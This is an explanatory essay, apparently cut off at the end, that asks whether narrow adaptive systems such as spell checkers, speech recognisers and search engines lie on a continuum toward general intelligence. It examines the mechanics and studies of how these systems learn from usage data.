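# Whether narrow adaptive software forms a continuum toward general intelligence

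## The claim and the terms it uses

Spell checkers, speech recognisers and search engines each do one kind of job, and most of them get better at it as people use them. Some technologists see this improvement as early progress toward general intelligence, which is the ability to do, or learn to do, a very wide range of cognitive tasks, including ones the builders did not foresee. On this view, narrow software and general intelligence lie on a continuum, and a spell checker is near the lower end. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) lists this idea as the first of four fallacies about AI, because getting better at one task need not bring a program any closer to doing the others.

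A search engine's correction of misspelled queries is an ordinary example of what the two sides disagree about. According to a textbook page from the Stanford NLP Group, Google treats "prittany spears" as one of several misspellings of Britney Spears. Google says that people misspell one query in ten. When a correction looks likely, Google suggests it under the words "did you mean"; when it looks nearly certain, Google shows results for the corrected query and offers a way back to the original spelling. Google uses the user's response to improve the system, whether or not the user accepts the suggestion. The Academy of Achievement's profile *Larry Page* gives a figure of more than 3.5 billion Google searches a day, of which some 350 million would be misspelled, though the two figures come from different years.

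A toy example shows what "improve" can mean here. Suppose a program stores one number, w, as its estimate of the probability that a person who types "carot" wants "carrot", and w starts at 0.60. Each time someone responds to the suggestion, the program sets y to 1 if they accept it or 0 if they reject it, then replaces w with w + 0.01 × (y − w). One acceptance would raise w from 0.60 to 0.604, and one rejection would lower it to 0.594. If nine people in ten accept, w gradually rises and settles around 0.90, the true share. The program's estimate for "carot" is then more accurate, but nothing else about the program has changed.

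Google's speller is much less compartmentalised than that. It is a neural network, a large web of simple arithmetic units, and it uses the same stored numbers to handle many different words, so what it learns from one error can help it correct another. This is useful because many misspelled queries appear only once. The network also uses the rest of the query, which is how it corrects "average home coast" to "average home cost". A defender of the continuum can fairly call this a small amount of general intelligence, because the program uses context to correct errors that were not in its training data. But what carries over from one typo to another is help with spelling, and Google reports no gain from it on any task outside search. Whether the case counts for or against the continuum depends a good deal on how the terms are defined.

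### The terms

A narrow system is software built to do one task or a small fixed family of tasks. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, give search engines, voice assistants such as Siri and the software of self-driving cars as examples. Such a system may far outperform people at its task, but it is narrow because that ability does not carry over to other tasks. They write that a self-driving car could not submit a valid chess move even if someone held a chessboard in front of its camera. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, offers a practical sign of narrowness, which is that a person usually has to reprogram or reconfigure the system after even a small change in context or specification before it works well again.

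General intelligence, called AGI when it is artificial, is harder to define. Goertzel, who helped spread the term by using it as the title of a 2005 book, concedes that it has no widely accepted precise definition. He thinks most researchers would agree that a generally intelligent system should handle problems quite unlike those its creators anticipated, and should transfer knowledge from one problem to others. Transfer means better performance on one task as a result of training on another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call a system generally intelligent to the extent that it can use information to achieve many different goals in many different settings. Nothing has general intelligence without limit, not even humans, so it comes in degrees.

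The word "general" can refer to breadth, the number of different things a system can do, or to openness, the ability to deal with something outside everything it has seen. A system can have one without the other. Goertzel argued that the chatbots of 2023 were still narrow, even though no single person could match their scope, and he suggested "closed-scope" as a better word than "narrow". Someone who measures breadth and someone who measures openness could disagree about how far along the continuum the same program is.

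The remaining terms describe how the software changes. Usage data are records of what people do with a deployed system, such as their queries, clicks, corrections and recordings. Google uses such data in "every step of the search process", according to documents from the United States search case against the company, excerpted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*. A model is the part of a program that uses stored numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Google's speller has more than 680 million weights (Google uses the near-synonym "parameters") and runs in under two milliseconds. Training adjusts the weights to raise or lower a quantity called the objective. In the toy speller, w is the only weight, and the objective measures how close w is to the share of people who accept.

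| | Spell checker | Speech recogniser | Search ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Propose the word the user meant | Turn sound into text | Put web pages in order for a query |
| Usage data | Typed words; accepted and rejected suggestions | Recordings; users' corrections to the text | Queries; clicks on results |
| What the weights capture | How likely each slip is, and how common each word | Which sounds go with which letters and words | How much each property of a page counts |
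| Objective | High probability for the intended word | Few wrong words | Useful pages near the top |

People choose every objective in that last row. Training then adjusts the weights to better meet that objective, and the trained program is released to users. Traditionally, the weights stay fixed while the program runs. Any further change comes either from a rule inside the running system or from the people who operate it. The phrase "learns from its users" doesn't distinguish between the two.

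### The claim as its proponents put it

Larry Page stated the idea in an interview in October 2000, when Google was two years old. (*In 2000 Larry Page said Google was ‘nowhere near’ the ultimate search* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) gives the month.) He said that "artificial intelligence would be the ultimate version of Google". In his view, a perfect search engine would understand everything on the web and exactly what the user wanted, so it could answer practically any question. He added that Google was nowhere near that but "we can get incrementally closer", and he said this was basically what the company worked on.

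Page still held this view in May 2002, when he said after a speech at Stanford that Google would fulfil its mission only when its search engine was "AI-complete", according to O'Reilly's *Google Speaks*. Researchers call a task AI-complete if doing it properly would require solving general intelligence. Page also told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that he expected the solution to involve a lot of computation and not so many clever algorithms. He reasoned that human DNA, the "programming" of a person, is about 600 megabytes when compressed, which is smaller than a modern operating system, so the underlying algorithms are probably not very complicated. If that is right, it is some reason to expect general intelligence from a fairly simple program run at great scale, but no reason to think that a search engine is that program.

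The argument from AI-completeness also has a gap, because it concerns only the finished task. Perfect search may well need general intelligence, but a given improvement to search may not be part of that intelligence, because an AI-complete task can have a large easy portion. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, whose team at Google Research began work on next-word prediction for a phone keyboard in 2015, makes this point about his own product in a book that Antikythera has put online. Filling in the word after "Humpty" requires only counting which words follow which. Giving the height of Mount Kilimanjaro in stacked pennies requires the mountain's height, the thickness of a penny and some arithmetic. Easy cases are more common, so a small and mediocre model is right often enough to speed up typing. A product can therefore improve steadily for years on the easy portion alone.

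Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, gave users a much larger role. Answering a 2009 question from Edge, an online magazine of science and ideas, he described a loop in which the web learns more as people use it more, and people use it more as it learns. He said that every click on a link and every new link makes the web smarter. He compared the dozens of geniuses trying to program an AI in a university laboratory with the billion people training one on the web, and thought the first genuine AI would most likely arise on the web rather than in a stand-alone supercomputer.

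Part of this loop is real, and the Google court documents describe it in some detail. More user data allow a search engine to improve its results; better results attract more users and earn more from each; more users bring more advertisers and more revenue; and the revenue pays for arrangements that bring in still more users. But this loop increases search quality and income, whereas Kelly wrote of "smartness" without saying at what. A search engine can get better at search on every turn of the loop without becoming able to do any new kind of task.

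Other proponents rely less on clicks. In a 2005 passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that "narrow AI will continue to become less narrow" because he expected researchers to refine existing methods, develop new algorithms, and increasingly combine many methods in intricate architectures.

Agüera y Arcas bases his argument on what he observed with LaMDA, a Google model from 2021. Most AI researchers, including him, had believed that common sense or reasoning would require an extra ingredient in the code, and nobody expected an excellent next-word predictor to be a real AI. LaMDA also predicted the next word, but at a far larger scale than earlier models and after training on a vast body of internet text. It could hold an interesting conversation and pass a range of aptitude tests. He argues that next-word prediction only looked narrow, because any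 test that can be written down is also a test of what word comes next, so the task includes every task a person can do at a keyboard. If he is right, a narrow-looking objective does not guarantee a narrow system. But the objectives of the speller and the ranker do not obviously include such a range of tasks, so LaMDA is a poor guide to those systems.

### Three claims in one word

These writers do not all assert the same thing. "Continuum" runs together at least three claims:

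- The scale claim: one common measure fits narrow and general systems alike.
- The descent claim: general systems developed out of the methods of narrow ones.
- The accumulation claim: adding and improving narrow components is enough to produce general intelligence.

Bicycles and rockets show how the scale claim can be true while the accumulation claim is false. A commuter's bicycle travels at perhaps 20 kilometres an hour, and a rocket carrying a satellite into low orbit reaches about 28,000. A racing bicycle is faster than the commuter's, so it is closer to the rocket on the scale of speed. Yet no series of better bicycles becomes a rocket, because the two move by different mechanisms. A bicycle moves because the rider's legs push a wheel against the road, and a rocket moves by throwing burnt fuel out behind it. Lighter frames and better gears do nothing to turn the first mechanism into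 the second.

Descent can also occur without accumulation. The Wright brothers made bicycles for a living, and chains and sprockets turned the propellers of their 1903 aeroplane. The aeroplane owes something to the bicycle, but it also needed wings, an engine and a way of steering in the air, none of which come from improving a bicycle. Accumulation does not require a common scale either. A workshop with enough single-purpose tools might manage any repair, although no single number would rank it against a workshop with a different set.

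Sorted this way, the proponents need different evidence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the scale claim in 2014, when he placed the best AI of the time far below humans on any reasonable metric of general ability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that any non-arbitrary single metric exists, but someone could accept their whole argument and still believe that general systems grew out of narrow ones. Agüera y Arcas's story about the phone keyboard supports descent. Page, Kurzweil and Kelly all need accumulation. Kurzweil relies on engineers to do the adding, and they may invent whatever is missing as they go, though a new algorithm is more than an improved component. Kelly's claim is stronger than Kurzweil's and harder to defend, because he relies on the public, whose clicks can only supply data to whatever system the engineers have built.

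Goertzel rejects accumulation. His "core AGI hypothesis" is that creating systems with broad scope and strong generalisation is qualitatively different from creating systems with much less of either. He reports that most researchers in the older AGI community have worked from some version of this assumption. People who came to the subject through the recent success of deep neural networks more often expect step-by-step improvement to lead to general intelligence.

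Google's search engine has moved toward what Page described. Quiroz-Gutierrez judges that Gemini, the company's language model, may be the closest it has come to his vision. Gemini has been part of Google Search since May 2025, in a tab called AI Mode that answers in ordinary sentences. By the same account, Google rushed to produce a language model after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, then built the result into search. The search engine therefore became more general because Google added a general component. This is compatible with the descent claim if language models themselves grew out of narrow ones, but it lends little support to the idea that a ranker fed with enough clicks would have become as general without them.

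## How spell checkers learn from what people type

The simplest spell checker learns nothing from its users. It flags any word missing from a fixed list and suggests the nearest word on the list. "Nearest" usually means the fewest edits, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one letter, or swaps two neighbouring ones. Cucerzan and Brill (2004), in *Spelling correction as an iterative process that exploits the collective knowledge*, trace this approach back to 1964 and describe its faults. It ignores how common each word is and the context in which it appears, so it cannot correct "crd" to "cord" after "power" but to "card" after "video". It accepts "golf war" because both words are on the list, and it flags "amd processors", a valid query. A longer list would not solve all of this, because more typing errors would happen to match a listed word.

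### The noisy-channel rule

A better rule treats the typed string t as the intended text c after it has passed through a "noisy channel" that sometimes changes letters. The program should pick the c that is most probable given t. By Bayes' theorem, that probability is P(c) × P(t given c) / P(t). Since P(t) is the same for every candidate, the program can ignore it and choose the c that maximises

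P(c) × P(t given c).

P(c) is the probability that someone wants to write c, before the program takes account of what they typed. A language model assigns such probabilities to sequences of words, and the simplest kind estimates them by counting how often each word or pair of words occurs in a large collection of text. P(t given c) is the probability that someone who wants to write c will type t. An error model estimates this probability from examples of errors paired with what the person meant to write.

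People often retype a search query they got wrong, and so unintentionally supply a misspelling and its correction. Kuznetsov and Urdiales (2021), in *Spelling Correction with Denoising Transformer*, collected such pairs from the search logs of HubSpot, a business software company. They looked for two queries that the same person had entered close together and that differed by one edit, with one at least 15 times as popular as the other. From 94 million queries they got about 195,000 pairs. About 39% of the errors replaced a letter, 33% added one, 18% dropped one and 11% swapped two. People often hit a neighbouring key, and they made more errors toward the end of a string than near the start.

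Cucerzan and Brill's log of web searches shows how the two factors work together. It contains "albert einstein" 4,834 times, "albert einstien" 525 times and "albert einstine" 149 times. Suppose someone types "albert einstine". Swapping the last two letters gives "einstien", while "einstein" requires moving the final "e" back two places. A checker that accepted any string in the log and considered only the edits could therefore choose "einstien". Now suppose the error model makes the swap three times as likely as the longer move. The raw counts can stand in for P(c), because dividing them all by the same total would not change the order. The correct spelling then scores higher, because 4,834 is more than three times 525.

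| Candidate | Count in the log | Assumed chance of the slip | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| albert einstein | 4,834 | 0.01 | 48.3 |
| albert einstien | 525 | 0.03 | 15.8 |

The correct spelling scores about three times as high as the alternative because it is so much more common. But this comparison leaves out the option of changing nothing. If someone who meant "albert einstine" would type it correctly nine times in ten, that candidate scores 149 × 0.9, or about 134, which is more than either of the others. This happens because the log counts what people typed, whereas P(c) should be the probability of what they meant, and hardly anyone meant "einstine". A program that learns from usage data therefore needs a way to tell a common misspelling from a real word. Cucerzan and Brill kept a trusted dictionary of about 200,000 entries alongside the log, and set different limits on how far the program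 could change words inside and outside it.

### Correcting in steps

Some misspellings are too far from the intended text to fix in one go. A program could allow more edits, but then it might also turn "log wood" into "dog food", which is a more popular query. Cucerzan and Brill instead had their program make a small correction and then treat the result as a new query:

1. "anol scwartegger" becomes "arnold schwartnegger".
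2. "arnold schwartnegger" becomes "arnold schwarznegger".
3. "arnold schwarznegger" becomes "arnold schwarzenegger".
4. The program finds nothing better and stops.

This works because mild misspellings are more common in the log than severe ones, and the correct spelling is usually the most common. A bad misspelling therefore tends to have a slightly better and more popular one close to it, so the program can correct it in steps, through other people's mistakes. The program could not change two neighbouring dictionary words in the same round, which protected queries like "log wood".

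Cucerzan and Brill tested the program on 1,044 different queries drawn at random from one day's log. Two people judged 864 of these valid and corrected the other 180. The researchers then removed or simplified one part of the program at a time. The table gives the percentage of queries on which each version agreed with the judges.

| Version of the program | Valid queries | Misspelled queries |
|---|---|---|
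| Full system | 84.8 | 67.2 |
| No query log | 82.1 | 52.8 |
| No dictionary | 72.2 | 61.1 |
| Single-word statistics only | 57.4 | 41.7 |
| Every edit equally likely | 83.3 | 66.1 |
| One round of correction only | 88.0 | 47.2 |

The program corrected misspelled queries better with only the log than with only the dictionary. Removing the dictionary did more harm to valid queries, which the program then changed far more often. Ignoring which words occur together hurt performance the most, while treating every kind of edit as equally likely made almost no difference. The program therefore used the log mostly to learn what people search for, and learned very little from it about how they mistype.

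More data helped only up to a point. As Cucerzan and Brill increased the log from one month to four, the share of misspelled queries that the program corrected rose from 66.1% to 67.2%, 68.9% and 69.4%. Accuracy on all queries rose from 80.7% to 81.8% with the second month, then fell to 81.6% and 81.2%. With four months of data instead of two, the program corrected about four more misspelled queries but wrongly changed about ten more valid ones. These numbers are small enough that chance could explain some of the change, but the larger log plausibly contributed, because it offers more alternatives to any string, including correct ones.

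### Fitting one person

A log from millions of people contains little about the names and projects that matter to one of them. *SSCS*, by Seth and Kokar, describes a checker that adapts to its user by reordering its suggestions. It has five correcting components, each for one kind of slip, such as typing a double letter once. Each component has a score, c/N, where N is the number of suggestions on offer and c goes up by one when the user accepts the component's suggestion and down by one otherwise. Suggestions from high-scoring components move up the list. Seth and Kokar report that the right word came first more than 80% of the time. However, they used artificial words such as "bc" and chose the "user's" selections in advance, so the test shows that the rule works as designed but not that it would help a real person.

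Google tried personalized spelling correction on a much larger scale. In *Personalized Online Spell Correction for Personal Search*, Gupta, Qin and colleagues (2019) gave each user of Gmail, Drive and Calendar search a private list of at most 50 phrases and 25 email addresses. The phrases came from the subjects of emails, titles of documents and names of events the user had recently dealt with. The method involved no training, and when the list was full, new entries replaced the oldest.

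The program compares the typed letters with each entry on the list and scores the difference. An ordinary edit adds 1 to the score, but each letter needed to finish an incomplete word adds only 0.08, because people see results while they are still typing. For example, someone who often handles messages about Investopedia, a finance website, might type "inest". Inserting the "v" adds 1 and completing the word with "opedia" adds 0.48, for a total of 1.48. The limit for a five-letter query is 2.42, so the program can make the correction. Google's general speller found no relevant email for the same query.

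In a month-long experiment on millions of users, the share of searches that led to a click rose by 31.55% in Gmail, 16.04% in Drive and 38.27% in Calendar. Gupta and colleagues measured these relative gains on the 3% of queries that the program changed, comparing them with queries in a control group that it would have changed. This is good evidence that personal data improves spelling correction. But little of this learning accumulates, because the list stays current by dropping old entries.

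### Neural spellers and phone keyboards

Google's older web speller relied on keyboard layout. Google explains that someone aiming for "u" was more likely to hit "y", the next key, than "z". The speller replaced letters with their neighbours until it reached a popular term. Google later replaced this method with its 680-million-weight neural network.

HubSpot's speller is much smaller, with 10 million weights, but it shows one way to train such a network. Kuznetsov and Urdiales took the 94 million logged queries, added artificial typos in the proportions found in real typos, and trained the network to restore the originals. On real search typos, a network trained with these realistic errors corrected 56.8%, against 43.7% for one trained with random errors. The usage data were useful here mainly as a guide to generating more training data.

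The most useful text for training a phone keyboard is private. *Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction* (2018) describes how Google trained a next-word predictor for Gboard, its phone keyboard, without collecting that text. In each round, a server sends the model's current weights to some phones. Each phone adjusts its copy to better predict what its owner has typed, then returns the changes. The server averages the changes, counting phones with more text more heavily. Suppose a weight starts at 0.60, a phone with 300 sentences moves it to 0.64, and a phone with 100 sentences moves it to 0.56. The new shared value is (300 × 0.64 + 100 × 0.56) / 400, or 0.62.

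Each training round needed 100 to 500 phones, and a phone could take part only while idle, charging and on an unmetered connection. After 3,000 rounds, over four or five days, the network had trained on 600 million sentences from 1.5 million phones. On text stored on phones, its top suggestion was right 15.8% of the time, compared with 15.0% for the same network trained on a server and 12.5% for the older system, which counted word sequences. In live use, people clicked on 2.35% of its suggestions, up from 2.13% for the older system, but the server-trained network did just as well on this measure.

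Predicting the next word and correcting the current one are different tasks, but both depend on P(c). Google also uses Gboard's language models to re-rank candidate words as people type, according to *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023). Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023) report in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* that Google has built correction models with federated learning too. But the 2018 network had a fixed vocabulary of 10,000 words, so training could change each word's probability but could not add new words. Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025), in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, describe a separate technique Google uses to search for new words on people's phones, which gives engineers only combined results.

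Sending weight changes also protects privacy less than it might seem to. *Two Models are Better than One* (Suliman and Leith, 2022) showed that an attacker could recover the words a Gboard user had typed, and often whole sentences, from what federated learning reveals. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that every Gboard language model trained on user data now has differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the trained model. This limit protects users from someone who has the finished model, but they still have to trust the server.

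### Recent work

Gboard's newer proofreading feature uses a large language model, and typed text has only a small role in training it. In *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked one of Google's Gemini models to imagine it was an English teacher and insert students' typical grammatical errors into clean sentences. They then used simple rules to add typing slips. This produced about 1.2 million pairs of faulty and clean sentences for training Gemini Nano, a smaller model.

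To find out which of these sentences resembled real typing, the researchers compared scores from two small language models, one trained only on public web text and the other also trained on users' phones by federated learning. If the phone-trained model gave a sentence a relatively higher probability, the sentence was likely to be typical of Gboard, so it got a higher weight. In a live test, the resulting proofreader brought improvements of 2.47% to 7.18% in measures such as how often people accepted its corrections. Proofreading a whole sentence is a broader job than fixing one word, but most of the ability came from Gemini, which was already general. The usage data helped fit that ability to the keyboard.

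Usage data plays a larger role at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE*, trained a speller on 180 million queries and short texts without marking any of them as right or wrong. Most typing errors in Chinese searches replace a character with another that sounds the same, so the program gives characters that sound alike the same code, and a network learns to recover the original characters from the codes. An English version might replace both "their" and "there" with one code and learn from the surrounding words which to write. A second network does the same for characters that look alike.

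Each query has a weight of log(1 + n) × e^(−λΔt), where n is the number of times people searched for it and Δt is its age. The logarithm limits the influence of popular queries, so a query with 1,000 searches counts about three times as much as one of the same age with 10. Yang and colleagues set λ so that a query from a year ago counts 0.6 times as much as a new one, and they update the weights every week. The platform's misspelling rate fell from 2.01% in September 2025 to 0.40% in October, after the full release, and was 0.33% in December.

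On Kuaishou's own queries, the speller scored 0.75 on a measure that combines missed and false corrections, where 1 is perfect. The best competing method, which used a general language model of 4 billion weights, scored 0.27. On a public set of queries, the speller scored 0.49 and the competing method 0.48. Much of the speller's advantage therefore seems to come from learning from one platform's searches. The competing models were also small by 2026 standards, so the result does not show that narrow spellers beat the best general systems.

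### When popular is wrong

These methods all tend to favour what is common, and common text is not always correct. Cucerzan and Brill point out that "britny spears" was a much more popular query than "bayesian nets", so no popularity cut-off could separate mistakes from valid queries. Use can also make the data worse. Yang and colleagues warn that a search platform may suggest a misspelling from its logs, people may click on it, and their clicks then return it to the logs as apparent evidence that it is a good query.

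These spell checkers do worst when someone means something unusual. When someone searched for "chinese porat also called xiamen", Cucerzan and Brill's program changed "porat" to "pirate" instead of "port". It also changed the name of one Kawasaki motorcycle to that of a more popular model. Two decades later, Kuaishou's speller rewrote a rare but valid query as a common phrase that sounds the same except for tone. Some people also choose the "wrong" character on purpose, as in a Chinese pun that writes "future prospects" with the character for money.

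Engineers can reduce the damage by making a speller more cautious. HubSpot's speller corrects a query only when its confidence score is high enough, which happens on 1.5% of queries. *Low-Latency Spell Correction for Japanese Music Search Queries* (2026) describes a speller that tries to correct 72% of misspelled queries, compared with 99% for a general language model, because a bad correction annoys users more than a missed one. The speller also has a list of popular queries with verified corrections. But the list protects only those queries, and caution leaves more real mistakes uncorrected.

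Correcting "porat" takes some knowledge of the world, in this case that Xiamen is a port. A log could supply a version of that fact if enough people typed "xiamen" and "port" together. Of the examples from spelling, this one best supports the continuum, and it is close to Page's argument about perfect search. But the knowledge would consist only of which words go together, and the speller would use it only to choose between spellings.

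The learning in these examples carries over to some new cases, but those cases are still spelling. Kuznetsov and Urdiales used a keyboard map to apply their English slip statistics to Arabic, Greek, Russian and Setswana, and the resulting spellers restored between 83% and 94% of test strings, though the slips in those tests were artificial too. Cucerzan and Brill's program corrected more queries with four months of logs than with one, but it did not gain the ability to answer them. P(c), the language model, had the most potential outside spelling and later became the basis of far more general systems.

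## How speech recognisers adjust to speakers and learn from recordings

A speech recogniser has much the same job as a spell checker, because it has to recover the intended words from an imperfect signal. Gales and Young (2007), in *The Application of Hidden Markov Models in Speech Recognition*, describe the design that almost every large recogniser used at the time. The program represents each hundredth of a second of sound as about 40 numbers. It then applies the noisy-channel rule from spelling and looks for the words w that maximise

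P(w) × P(sound given w).

A language model again supplies P(w), while an acoustic model supplies P(sound given w). The acoustic model splits words into basic sounds, such as the three in "bat". English has about 40 of these sounds. For each one, the model stores the average of the numbers measured when people say it, and how much those numbers vary. A sound also depends on its neighbours (the "oo" in "mood" differs from the "oo" in "cool"), so the model needs many versions of each. *Speaker Adaptation* (Renals, 2016) puts the total for a large recogniser at about 100,000 stored averages.

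If someone mumbles a request for the band Imagine Dragons, the acoustic model might score "maj and dragons" higher. But a good language model would score "imagine dragons" so much higher that it would have the higher product of the two scores.

A speech recogniser can improve in three ways. It can adjust to one speaker within minutes, the company that runs it can retrain it on recordings and release a new version, and a separate program can learn each day from requests that users had to rephrase.

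### Adjusting to one speaker

Early dictation software needed a long sample of its owner's voice. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Ray Kurzweil recalls that a $5,000 package from 1985 recognised 1,000 words and required three hours of training, while a later $50 package recognised 100,000 words and required five minutes. Renals reports that a recogniser built for one speaker can have a word error rate two to three times lower than one built for everybody with the same amount of training data. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.

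Few people will record enough speech to train a recogniser from scratch. Adaptation therefore starts from a recogniser for everybody and moves its stored averages toward the new speaker. One method, which Gauvain and Lee developed at AT&T Bell Laboratories, is maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation. It updates each average, or mean, as follows:

new mean = (τ × old mean + sum of observations) / (τ + number of observations)

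The constant τ (tau) sets how much weight the old mean gets, as if the program had already made τ observations at that value. Suppose τ is 10, the old mean is 0, and the new speaker's observations average 2. Ten observations sum to 20, so the new mean is 20/(10 + 10) = 1.0. Ninety observations sum to 180, so the new mean is 180/(10 + 90) = 1.8. With no observations, the mean stays at 0. Engineers typically set τ between 2 and 20. A real recogniser cannot determine with certainty which stored mean an observation belongs to, so for each mean it weights the observation by the probability that it belongs to that mean.

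MAP estimation is limited because it adjusts only the means for sounds the speaker has made. A minute of speech gives 6,000 observations, so even if each belonged to a different mean, 94,000 of the 100,000 means would stay the same. The method works better with hours of speech. Renals gives the example of using tens of hours of recordings to adapt a recogniser from telephone conversations to meetings.

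Maximum likelihood linear regression (MLLR) needs much less speech because it moves many means with one shared transform:

new mean = A × old mean + b

Suppose a recording contains two sounds with old means of 0 and 2, and the speaker's own averages for them are 1 and 4. Multiplying each old mean by A = 1.5 and adding b = 1 gives both averages. The program can then move the mean of a third sound, which the speaker has not yet made, from 4 to 7. In a real recogniser, A is a 40-by-40 table and b is a list of 40 numbers, and the program chooses the values that make the speaker's recording most probable. It estimates only 1,640 numbers to move 100,000 means, which contain 4 million numbers in total.

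Sharing a transform makes sense because voices differ in systematic ways. Gales and Young explain, for example, that a longer vocal tract shifts the resonant frequencies of speech roughly linearly. According to Renals, MLLR works with about one minute of speech and reduces word errors by 10% to 15%. With more speech, the program can divide the sounds into groups and fit a separate transform to each.

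One method of adapting a neural recogniser to a new speaker gives each unit in the network an adjustable strength, initially 1, and changes only those strengths. On recordings of TED talks, the method lowered the word error rate from 15.2% to 13.7%.

These adjustments fit the recogniser to one voice and don't add any words to its vocabulary. A transform that suits one speaker could easily make the recogniser worse for the next.

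### Retraining on recordings

To adapt to a speaker, the program needs a transcript of what the speaker said. If the person reads a set text aloud, that text is the transcript. Otherwise the program can make its own. It recognises the speech, fits a transform to the result, and repeats both steps until the transcript stops changing.

Companies can apply the same idea to large collections of recordings, a method called self-training. The current recogniser transcribes the recordings and gives each stretch a confidence score. Engineers train a new model on the high-confidence stretches, usually alongside speech that people have transcribed, and release it if it does better in tests. In *Adaptation Algorithms for Neural Network-Based Speech Recognition*, Bell, Fainberg and colleagues (2020) call the machine-made transcripts "pseudo-labels" and note that dropping the low-confidence stretches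 helps to avoid reinforcing errors.

A recogniser can learn from its own output because the words around an unclear sound often reveal what it was. If a lorry drowns out part of "traffic" in "turn left at the traffic lights", the language model can still supply the word. The new acoustic model then has an example of how "traffic" sounds over the noise of a lorry.

The method fails when the recogniser is confident and wrong. Suppose 100 people dictate the name "Xiamen", and the recogniser writes "shaman" with high confidence for 80 of them and low confidence for the other 20. The filter discards the 20 doubtful transcripts and keeps the 80 confident ones. The new model then trains on 80 recordings of "Xiamen" labelled "shaman", so it will probably make the same mistake with more confidence, and more recordings would make this worse.

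The damage from such errors depends partly on how much of the model can change. Bell and colleagues cite some evidence that mistakes in the first transcript have little effect on adaptation methods with few adjustable numbers. A plausible reason is that 1,640 numbers can capture the overall character of a voice but not dozens of separate mistakes. The usual objectives for training neural networks are more sensitive to bad transcripts. Engineers can reduce the risk by training on several possible transcripts of each recording instead of only the most probable one. But if every candidate is wrong, the correct word has to come from outside the recogniser, such as from a person who transcribes the recording or a user who tries again.

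### Learning from rephrased requests

When a spoken request fails, people often rephrase it. Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents*, describe how Amazon used this habit to improve its voice assistant, Alexa. They took three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers and divided them into sessions, with at most 45 seconds between one request and the next. A session counted as a failure if the user ended it by saying something like "stop", or if Alexa could not carry out the last request. Every other session counted as a success.

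From these sessions, a program calculates how often people go from one request to another and how often each request succeeds. It scores a possible rewrite by multiplying the chance that people reach the new request by the chance that the new request succeeds. Suppose Alexa transcribes 100 requests as "play maj and dragons". Two satisfy the user, 40 users go on to "play imagine dragons", and 90% of those second attempts succeed. The rewrite scores 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.36, compared with 0.02 for leaving the request unchanged. If no other request scores higher, the program adds the rewrite to a table.

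The program updates the table every day, and a statistical test removes rewrites that cause more failures than the original requests did. Alexa looks up each new request in the table and substitutes the rewrite, if there is one, without asking the user.

The researchers judged 93.4% of 5,679 of the table's rewrites accurate. A neural network trained on pairs of failed and successful requests reached only 55.2% on the same requests, but it could rewrite any request, while the table covered only requests that people had already made and rephrased. In a live test lasting over two weeks, the table reduced failures by more than 30% compared with no rewriting. Three months after launch, rewrites that clearly helped outnumbered those that clearly harmed by 11.8 to 1. Amazon used another trained model to detect failures, so these figures depend partly on how well that model identifies dissatisfied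 users.

Some rewrites did more than correct the recogniser's errors. The program learned to replace "don't ever play that song again" with "thumbs down this song", which Alexa could carry out. It also learned to correct people who asked for a radio station at the wrong frequency. But it wrongly changed "play carter five by lil wayne" to "play carter four by lil wayne", probably because some of the logs came from a time when requests for the fifth album usually failed and people settled for the fourth.

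The table is applied only after speech recognition, so the recogniser learns nothing from it. Alexa could keep transcribing "imagine" as "maj and" for years while the table corrected the transcript each time.

Rewrites also affect the data from which the program later learns. In *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (2022), Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues give the example of "play theme", which the program learns to replace with "play team by lorde". Once the rewrite is live, requests logged as "play theme" start to succeed. The program then calculates that they need no rewrite and drops it, so the failures return and the cycle repeats. Treating every rewrite as if the user had said it causes a different problem. If the program wrongly changes "play la da dee" to "play lady", the resulting failures count against "play lady", a request that had worked.

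The researchers compared how well each request does with and without its rewrite, and weighted the rewrite accordingly. They report a relative reduction in failures of up to 31.22%. The program could not have made this repair itself because its old rule did not distinguish a good request from a bad request with a good rewrite, so people had to notice the problem and change the rule.

### Whisper

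From about 2015, researchers increasingly replaced the separate acoustic and language models with a single neural network. One such network, OpenAI's Whisper, can transcribe new speakers without enrolment, in which a system first learns from a sample of the person's voice. This is mainly because its training data was large and included many different voices, microphones and rooms. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes training it on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet, including 117,000 hours in 96 languages other than English.

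Radford and colleagues trained Whisper without self-training, which was then common in large-scale speech recognition. They also tried to remove transcripts that older recognisers had produced, so that Whisper would not learn "transcript-ese". Signs of such transcripts included text entirely in capitals or without commas. Some machine errors remained in the training data. Most of the 9,000 hours of supposedly Welsh speech with English translations was English speech that an automatic language detector had mislabelled. Whisper translated Welsh much worse than that amount of data would suggest.

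On LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook recordings, Whisper had a word error rate of 2.7%, the same as an older model that had trained on LibriSpeech. Across a wider range of recordings, including phone calls and meetings, Whisper's rate averaged 12.8% and the older model's 29.3%. Two systems can therefore perform equally on one test and very differently on others, which makes them hard to place on a single scale.

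More data helped Whisper less and less with English. Radford and colleagues trained medium-sized versions on different amounts of data:

| Hours of training audio | English word error rate (%) | Translation into English (BLEU score, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5 | 0.2 |
| 13,621 | 14.4 | 7.9 |
| 54,486 | 10.9 | 19.2 |
| 681,070 | 9.9 | 24.8 |

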